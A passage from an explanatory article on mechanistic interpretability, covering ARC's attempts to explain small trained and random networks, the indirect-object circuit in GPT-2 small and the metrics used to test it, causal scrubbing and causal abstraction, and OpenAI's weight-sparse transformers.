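ARC therefore looked for neurons with a recognisable job and worked out what five of the 16 do. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step (or zero, if there has been no positive number), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. Neuron 7 measures how far the newest number falls short of the largest. Neurons 6 and 1 measure the same thing, except that neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the newest and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that.

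The table shows their activations for the inputs 0.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3, if we round the relevant parameters to whole numbers:

| Newest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the last row, neuron 7's activation is 0.9 because 0.3 is 0.9 less than 1.2. Neuron 6 leaves out 0.8, which makes no difference because 1.2 is still the largest number. Neuron 1's activation is only 0.5 because it leaves out 1.2, and the largest remaining number is 0.8. The difference between neurons 7 and 1 shows that 1.2 was the largest number, and adding 0.3 to neuron 1's activation gives 0.8, the second-largest number.

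ARC used this trick to build another network by hand. Its 22 neurons compute the largest number with each of the ten positions left out in turn, and the network is right 99 percent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many connections that can't be ignored, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. The descriptions of the five neurons are also only approximate, and the errors are more serious for the more complicated neurons. No one can yet deduce from this analysis that the network's accuracy is 95.3 percent rather than, say, 90.

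### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling. ARC would consider such a method a major breakthrough, although it would fall short of full understanding.

Several readers soon began working on the problem. One described four of the neurons quite accurately in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network represents its answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. These are advances, but they rely partly on patterns that people noticed by running the network. A mechanistic estimate would have to deduce those patterns from the parameters.

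The boldest claim comes from a commenter on *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano's announcement that he was coming back as executive director. The commenter claims to have computed the network's accuracy exactly from its parameters, as 0.953019, and says that this agrees with sampling. The code is private, and the description is a summary that the commenter had an AI model write. The agreement to six decimal places is also a reason for caution, because sampling is that precise only after tens of billions of runs. If the commenter did fewer, the two figures may come from the same samples, in which case the calculation wouldn't be an independent prediction.

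In the same discussion, Christiano writes that "we can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks", and that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. He presumably means explaining them with an automatic method that would also work on larger networks, since ARC had already analysed the networks with 10 and 32 parameters by hand. Nobody has publicly shown that they have met the challenge.

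ARC has been focusing on networks with random parameters. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks made only of MLP layers, with up to 256 neurons in each. They started from the known distribution of the inputs and calculated, layer by layer, the average of each neuron's activation, how much it varies, and how the activations of two or more neurons vary together. This gave them an estimate of the network's average output without running the network on any input.

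With four hidden layers, such a network has about 328,000 parameters, and the best versions of the method were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. With two hidden layers, they were about 1,000 times as efficient. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. The method also gave useful estimates of the probabilities of rare outputs, even when those probabilities were far too small for a similar amount of sampling to detect.

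So ARC can beat sampling on a random network with more than 700 times as many parameters as the trained network it failed on. The number of parameters clearly isn't the main difficulty. In a random network, a few statistics capture nearly everything that matters for the average, but training arranges the parameters in ways these statistics can miss. Wu and colleagues suspect that explaining a trained network will require a record of its training, so that researchers can separate this arrangement from the remaining randomness.

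The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invites the public to improve on these methods, with prizes of at least $100,000. The contest also uses random networks. ARC hopes to solve those first and then work out how to adapt the methods after each training step, because good methods for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models".

### What this implies for 13 billion parameters

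Llama 2 13B has 30 million times as many parameters as the network that ARC can't explain. ARC argues that understanding its small networks is "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks. A full explanation of a language model would have to cover how it finds the second-largest of ten numbers. It would be strange if researchers could explain that, along with everything else in the model, but couldn't explain a small network that does only that task.

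This is a strong argument about full understanding, but a language model might find the second-largest number in a way that is easier to explain. The trained network has only 16 neurons for ten numbers, so it can't devote a neuron to each useful quantity. The handmade network is easy to read partly because it has 22. A larger model has more room to keep things separate, but it also has far more to store, and if the superposition hypothesis is right, language models are short of neurons too.

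Many people would also say that ARC understands the 432-parameter network better than its own standard suggests. ARC can explain a good method for finding the second-largest number and use it to write a more accurate network, which is close to the test of understanding that Lillicrap and Kording proposed. But this method may not be the one the trained network mostly uses, and it doesn't predict which inputs the trained network gets wrong.

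How much this matters depends on why someone wants to understand the model. A person can explain why Llama 2 wrote "big" without predicting the model's accuracy to several decimal places. Ruling out a rare and dangerous output requires something like ARC's standard, because the small part of the model's behavior that a rough explanation misses could include that output.

Less ambitious methods already tell researchers something about larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire and its collaborators, splits a language model's parameters into simple pieces. Only a small fraction of these are needed to account for the model's behaviour on any one input. The model behaves the same way when the researchers remove many of the other pieces, even if they choose the combination most likely to break it. This is good evidence that a person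 could examine a single answer without considering the whole model. The method doesn't explain what all the pieces do together, and the researchers say it identifies parts for further analysis.

It is also unclear how to apply ARC's standard to a language model. The second-largest-number networks receive inputs from a normal distribution, which has an exact formula, and ARC's calculations start from that formula. No formula describes the texts that people give to Llama 2. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as its analysis of the model is mechanistic, but it has spent very little time on this problem.

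Christiano thinks that scaling up depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that an automatic search could find the explanation about as easily as training produces the network. He thinks the second is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Even if ARC succeeded, a person might not comprehend the model, because ARC doesn't require its explanations to be readable by humans.

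## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and how explanations are tested

Researchers who study language models usually aim for less than ARC's standard. They pick one behaviour, look for the components that produce it, and test whether they have found the right ones. The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as Llama 2 13B, and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

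Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is the indirect object, "Mary". They generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher score than the other name 99.3 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy on this task, but the two figures aren't comparable because Wang and colleagues compared only the scores of the two names.

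In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Neel Nanda, who also worked on the addition network, calls this perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model.

### One sentence through the circuit

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and writing down the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads do roughly this, and they sort the heads into seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, where layers and heads are both numbered from zero.

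| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it is "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", find the first one |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", find "went", which followed the first one |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", steer later heads away from "John" |
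| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Small, unless the name movers are missing |

First, the previous-token heads add information about "John" to the state of "went". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to "went" because its state now contains that information. Induction heads normally help a model continue repeated text, for example by predicting "Kowalska" after a second "Anna" when "Anna Kowalska" appeared earlier. Here, the duplicate-token and induction heads both write the position of the first "John" into the state of the second.

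At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) put about half of their attention on the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads wrote there. The name movers form their queries from this information, which reduces their attention to both occurrences of "John". On average, they put 59 percent of their attention on "Mary". They copy whatever they attend to, so the score of "Mary" rises. The negative name movers partly undo this increase. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which lowers its loss when it is wrong.

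Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output, using path patching. To test whether head 9.9 affects the output directly, they ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". They then reran the original, replacing the head's output with its output from the other sentence, but only along routes to the final scores that didn't pass through another head. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank, the head had contributed to it. Only a few heads mattered much. They then used the same method to find which earlier heads affected the name movers' queries, and so on back to the first layers.

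"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested whether the name mover heads copy the names they attend to. It calculated what each head would output if the head attended only to one name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads carry both the name that appears twice and the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the heads' outputs on the original sentence with their outputs on altered ones. The logit, or final score, for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" was close to 2.31p + 0.99t. Here p is 1 if the replacement outputs carry the position of "John" and −1 if they carry that of "Mary", and t is 1 if they carry the name "John", −1 if they carry "Mary" and 0 if they carry a random name.

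| Position | Name | Measured lead of "Mary" | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John's | John | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| John's | random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John's | Mary | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Mary's | John | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Mary's | random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary's | Mary | −3.16 | −3.30 |

When the two disagree, the position wins. For this task, four heads with about 800,000 parameters therefore reduce to two facts.

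### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test whether the 26 heads were enough, Wang and colleagues ablated all the others, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves what these sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name. They scored the circuit in three ways.

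Faithfulness measures how well the circuit does the task compared with the whole model. In the whole model, "Mary" leads "John" by 3.56 on average, and a lead of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely. With only the circuit, the lead drops by 0.46 to 3.10, which is 87 percent of the original. At that lead, "Mary" is about 22 times as likely as "John".

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical sets of components, and either is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one set will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness is meant to catch this. If K is any group of heads in the circuit, removing K should have the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model:

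incompleteness = |lead in the circuit without K − lead in the model without K|

In the example, removing the known set destroys the circuit but leaves the model working, so the score is high.

There are too many groups of heads to try them all. Wang and colleagues got low scores when they chose groups at random or removed one of their seven groups at a time. But when they built K one head at a time to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's normal lead. The groups found this way mixed heads with different roles, and the researchers couldn't explain them. Something in the model evidently helps with the task in a way the explanation doesn't cover.

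A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a situation in which removing it made a difference, and found an effect of at least 1 percent of the original lead, which is a low threshold. The circuit's boundary is also partly a matter of choice. The researchers counted a head as a backup name mover only if it had an effect of more than 2 percent after they removed the name movers, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. The circuit had 28 heads in an earlier workshop version of *Interpretability in the Wild*.

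Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had 13 heads and no negative or backup name movers. The simpler circuit's lead was within 0.1 of the whole model's, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. Anyone who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred it, but it did worse on completeness when the researchers removed random groups of heads. Their step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

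Wang and colleagues did not expect to find backup name movers. When they removed all three name movers, the heads that seemed to produce the answer, the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers even when nothing has been removed. The other four are more varied, and one of them attends mainly to "John". The researchers suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that the model learns to work without them.

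### Scores that depend on the ablation

The figure of 87 percent also depends on how the researchers removed the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got scores above 100 percent and below zero. A score above 100 percent means the circuit gives "Mary" a larger lead over "John" than the whole model does, and a score below zero means it ranks "John" higher.

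They varied whether the test replaced a head's whole output or only what it sends to particular later components, and whether the replacement was an average or the activation from one other sentence. They also varied whether the test ablated circuit heads at the token positions where they supposedly do nothing or left them alone everywhere. The explanation specifies connections between heads at particular positions, so the version that ablates individual connections and distinguishes positions should suit it best. That version gave a typical score well over 100 percent.

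The score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose "Mary" leads by 4 in one sentence and 1 in another when the full model runs, and by 3 and 2 when the circuit runs alone. The average lead is 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so comparing averages gives the circuit a score of 100 percent. But the circuit recovers 75 percent of the lead in the first sentence and 200 percent in the second, and averaging those percentages gives 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues compared the averages, which gives their circuit lower scores than averaging the percentages.

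The scores for individual sentences also varied widely, and a few ran into the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can occur when the model barely prefers one name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. But even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but often fails to match it on a particular sentence. Someone who wants to know why the model wrote "Mary" in one sentence needs a circuit that matches the model on that sentence.

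Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, not that circuits are meaningless. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test has to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name. Replacing them with averages keeps that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name. The researchers checked this idea on tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms. Three automatic methods had failed to recover the correct circuits completely, but all three succeeded once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it.

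This defence is convincing, but it narrows the claim. Wang and colleagues' circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in sentences of a certain form, given that it will output a name.

### Replacing a component with code

A more demanding test is to replace a component with hand-written code and see whether the model still works. Paul Christiano recommended this in his 2021 *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, which discuss an experiment on curve detectors, neurons in an image model that respond to curved lines. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy by 3.3 percent. Replacing them with a hand-written curve-detection algorithm restored half of the lost accuracy.

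Christiano considered success at this kind of replacement much stronger evidence than anything researchers then had about neural networks, but he had reservations about this result. The sample was small, so some of the effect might be noise. Setting neurons to zero may also do far more damage than training a network without them, in which case even a replacement that got only some crude statistics right might recover half of the lost performance. And curve detectors may be among the easiest neurons to explain. He wanted researchers to aim for at least the full original performance, and thought they could get much closer with more work, since the hand-written version ignored colour, for example.

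The addition network passed a test like this when Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of its neurons with formulas and its loss hardly changed. Passing shows that the code supplies what the rest of the network needs on the inputs tested, but not that the component computes it in the same way, so it helps to replace small parts. A program that outputs whichever name appears only once would agree with GPT-2 small on nearly all of Wang and colleagues' sentences but provide no evidence about the model's attention heads.

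### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation by swapping activations that, according to the explanation, differ only in irrelevant ways. If the explanation is right, the swaps should not change the model's behavior.

For example, Wang and colleagues claim that the duplicate-token and induction heads contribute the position of the first "John", and that the name itself doesn't matter. If so, replacing these heads' outputs on the original sentence with their outputs on "When Alice and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to" should make little difference, because the repeated name is in the same place. The researchers made swaps of this kind and found almost no change. When they used sentences where that position was different, the lead of "Mary" fell at least 88 percent as much as it did when they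 altered the S-inhibition heads themselves.

This checked one claim, whereas a full causal scrub makes every swap that the explanation permits, throughout the network, and measures how much of the original performance remains. An explanation that omits something important will permit a swap that lowers performance. If performance holds up, the explanation has probably captured what matters for average performance on those inputs, though errors on different inputs can cancel out in the average. The test is informative only about explanations that rule something out, because the claim that everything in the network matters permits no swaps and so always passes.

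The method also takes a lot of computation, because it treats each path from the input to the output separately. In every layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, then go through the MLP or bypass it. That makes 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths through 12 layers, even ignoring token positions. Miller and colleagues note that this often makes the test impractical.

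### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction starts with a complete algorithm and tests whether the network implements it. For example, the task might be to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". One algorithm for this task uses a single intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other person's name. Kristi is the second person mentioned, so the algorithm outputs "Juana".

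To test the algorithm, a researcher replaces the variable's value with its value from another sentence, in which the first person is the giver. The algorithm now answers "Kristi". The researcher then copies the activations thought to hold this variable from the network's run on that sentence into its run on the original, and checks whether the network's answer also changes to "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. A high score is evidence that those activations play the same causal role as the variable, which agreement between outputs without swaps can't show.

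A variable may not correspond to any particular neurons, so researchers first transform the activations with a function called an alignment map, then swap part of the result and transform it back. Most use linear maps, which amount to rotating the activations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly.

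Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map is unrestricted, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task passes the test for any algorithm for that task. One assumption is that no layer loses information about the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore identify the whole sentence from the activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and select activations that lead the network to give that answer. The network then passes even though the map is doing the algorithm's computation.

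They then showed that such maps can be trained, using language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the algorithm about the two friends. With non-linear maps, the models scored 100 percent even when their parameters were random. The algorithm also fitted the two smallest trained models, though less well, even though those models can't do the task. When the researchers followed the largest model through training, linear maps gave a near-perfect score only for the trained model.

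The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, and the last result supports it. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough, which suggests that the trained model represents something like the variable. But linear maps will miss any information that a model stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

They also point out that their proof shows only that a perfect map exists. The map amounts to extreme overfitting, and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This limits the theorem's practical implications, but it doesn't invalidate the experiments, in which the researchers measured accuracy on examples they hadn't used to train the maps.

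### Many explanations for one network

Even without complicated maps, several incompatible explanations can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to do this. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and combine the results.

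The researchers first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, and found 85 such circuits. They then tried to assign a logical role to each neuron in them. On average, about 536 different assignments fitted each circuit, for 45,543 explanations in total. When they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them, they found 159 that passed the interchange test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

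As the researchers increased the size of each layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Selecting only the simplest circuits still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

One of several replies that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that explanations needn't be unique if they are useful. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had warned that swapping activations can switch on pathways that a network doesn't normally use, which would make an explanation misleading. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues answered, in part, that such an explanation can still predict and control the model's behaviour. This is a good answer for someone who wants to change one behaviour, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what the model will do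 on unusual inputs, where two explanations that agree on the tested examples may differ.

Another reply is that physics also has rival descriptions. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe motion in terms of different quantities but make identical predictions. The analogy seems weak, because explanations that assign different roles to a neuron should often predict different results when someone alters it. A more detailed experiment might settle the matter, at least in some cases, as with the clock and pizza algorithms for addition.

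The networks are also tiny and very unlike language models. Networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model has to learn a great many things, so it may have fewer explanations too. But the backup name movers suggest that GPT-2 small has spare capacity, and Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show it. Some researchers have tried to reduce the problem by training models with far fewer connections, which have smaller circuits.

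### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines a valid explanation in this field as model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers the neural network itself but not the software around it, such as the program that picks tokens at random or lets a chatbot search the web. Wang and colleagues' circuit is clearly one, since it explains the scores that GPT-2 small assigns to two names. This scope limits what such explanations can do, because people mostly deal with whole systems, and a system of several models may behave in ways that no single model explains.

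An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the model, not just to ideas that help people make predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a non-ontic explanation is the theory that grokking happens because generalising circuits are more efficient than memorising ones, since efficiency is a hypothesised measure. The attention heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are real components with known parameters. The seven groups are less clearly real, because the number of heads depended partly on a threshold and some backup heads have little in common.

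A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect, without unexplained gaps. The circuit explains some of the steps well, particularly those from the S-inhibition heads to the output. But Wang and colleagues don't know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how the induction heads produce information about position. They also left the MLP layers untouched. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those later layers together made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore lacks an essential part of the mechanism, and by a strict reading it fails this condition.

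Wang and colleagues tested their explanation with a prediction that could have turned out to be wrong. The circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, so a passage that repeats both names should confuse the model. They inserted "Mary had a good day" between a sentence about John and Mary's trip to the store and one in which John gives somebody a bottle of milk. On passages like this, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. The prediction was right, but the researchers admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the model does with them.

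Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish faithfulness to a model's behaviour, which the 87 percent measures, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer that illustrates the difference. The answer describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the score of "John" at the final position, whereas Wang and colleagues found that these heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend. Both accounts explain the output "Mary", but they describe different mechanisms.

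Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that no single explanation is best for every purpose. How precise an explanation must be depends on its use, and what counts as precise is itself a choice. They think that networks that generalise contain structure for researchers to find, but a model might use concepts that no human could understand, however well they were explained. Their "principle of explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that humans can understand everything important in a model, or, in a weaker form, most of it. They consider the weaker form essential to the whole field, and leave the arguments for and against it to future work.

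## Language models trained to be readable

Wang and colleagues had to work with GPT-2 small as OpenAI had trained it, including its backup heads. Another option is to train a new language model whose computations are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by keeping almost all of a transformer's weights at zero.

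### Almost every weight at zero

Each neuron in Llama 2 13B has 15,360 weights, which connect it to every entry of a token's state, so a concept can easily end up spread across many neurons. In the new models, each neuron has only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Spreading a concept across many neurons would use up connections the model needs elsewhere.

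Training is fairly ordinary apart from one extra step. After each update, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two of the weights 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.02, they become 0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0. A weight at zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. The program keeps all the weights at first, then lowers the share it keeps over roughly the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A milder rule sets about three quarters of the activations to zero.

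The models learned from Python code written by versions of GPT-4, and most had eight layers and states of 2,048 numbers. The one part that stayed dense is a table of how likely one token is to follow another, for every pair in the 2,048-token vocabulary. Its 4.2 million entries are easy to interpret, and because of it the sparse weights don't have to store the same statistics.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. These circuits are made of nodes and edges, which are much smaller parts than attention heads. A node is a single neuron, a single entry of a query, key or value, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the state. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They found each circuit by pruning, an automatic procedure that gives every node a switch and adjusts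 the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node that is switched off is held at its average activation over the training data. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, at which the right token typically gets a probability of about 86 percent.

### A circuit with nine edges

A Python string has to close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and nine edges.

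At an opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer add two signals to the token's state. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value. The query at the current token is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark at any distance and copies the value. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

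The query isn't perfectly constant. Fixing it at one number for all text raised the model's loss about 18 percent as much as removing it did. The circuit's two neurons, its key and its value have 41 edges in total, most of which lead to parts of the network that this explanation doesn't cover.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes one list bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment would make it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Both predictions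 were correct. This is better evidence for their explanation than a high score on the original task, because they used it to predict errors on a different kind of input.

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Leo Gao, who led the project, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that such circuits are often simple enough to understand fully in a day. He contrasts them with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, but concedes that the comparison is awkward because his team built new models instead of explaining an existing one.

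### Circuit size and cost

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training text. Setting more weights to zero made the circuits even smaller but worsened the model's predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrank the circuits and improved the predictions, probably because training had more places to put those weights. But the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability, and Llama 2 13B has hundreds of times as many.

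Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are too scattered to form them. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits. Gao and colleagues think that even chips designed for sparse models couldn't make them fully as efficient as dense ones, and they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model with their method.

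Gao reportedly told MIT Technology Review that a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-3 might be possible. His team's paper proposes a series of readable models "up to the capability level of GPT-3" but gives no date, and in his own post Gao names a readable GPT-1 as the nearer goal. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, including one with 13 billion parameters, but a sparse model that matched GPT-3's ability could have a very different number of weights. It would also be a new model, so building it would not make Llama 2 13B any easier to read.

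### Circuits that pruning creates

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits in two ways. When they replaced everything outside a circuit with averages, the circuit still did its task. When they removed only the circuit, the model did much worse. Their averages came from all kinds of training text, which makes the test stricter than Wang and colleagues' test, which used averages over similar sentences. It is still weaker than causal scrubbing, which was much harder to pass, even partly, in early trials.

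*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsensical task. "when rita went to the woods," should continue with "when", and the same sentence about Leo should continue with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for choosing correctly between "she" and "he". Pruning can evidently produce behaviour that the whole model never had.

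Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the sentences used for pruning, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun for the gender opposite to Mia's, without using Leo's. This rule fails on sentences where both people have the same gender. The whole model got 81 percent of these right, but many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of them wrong. In other circuits, some nodes responded to different things before and after pruning.

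Drori set the switched-off activations to zero because this gave smaller circuits, and suspects that using averages would have given more faithful ones, but with perhaps 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. The results show that a small, readable circuit with a good score can be wrong about the model, but because Drori used zeros, they don't directly refute Gao and colleagues' circuits. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model, which would be unlikely if pruning had created the circuit.

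### The rest of the weights

Even if the published circuits are right, they cover very little of each model. Gao writes that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally "not nearly as interpretable" as those in the circuits his team picked.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and tested whether a short rule could describe when each one matters. They set each weight to zero in turn, recorded how much the loss rose, and had a language model propose rules based on the most affected tokens. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring this weight only at those two words undid all of the increase in loss, while restoring it everywhere else undid none.

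To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75 percent of the damage, and the places it excluded could account for at most 25 percent. It also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens and hold reliably on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
| --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

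Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity clearly helps, but at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in these samples still lack a reliable rule. The true share of explainable weights may be higher, since the rules could use only nearby tokens and not, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. But these rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

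A readable model can still have too many weights for one person to explain. A researcher who explained nine weights a day, the number in the quotation-mark circuit, would need about 3,000 years for a model with 10 million nonzero weights. The work would presumably speed up as patterns recurred, but nobody knows by how much.

### Bridges to a dense model

To help people understand existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained some of their sparse models together with "bridges" placed before every attention and MLP part. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps, one from the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and one back. Training rewards the two models for being interchangeable, so that a forward pass can start in one, cross a bridge, finish in the other and still give the dense model's predictions.

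The researchers tried this with a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark and found the entry in the sparse model's state that recorded the type of mark. They calculated how that entry would change if the mark were single, sent the change across the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of writing a single closing mark rose steeply. In a second experiment, they altered an entry that distinguishes lines starting with words like "while", which end in a colon, from lines starting with "return". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

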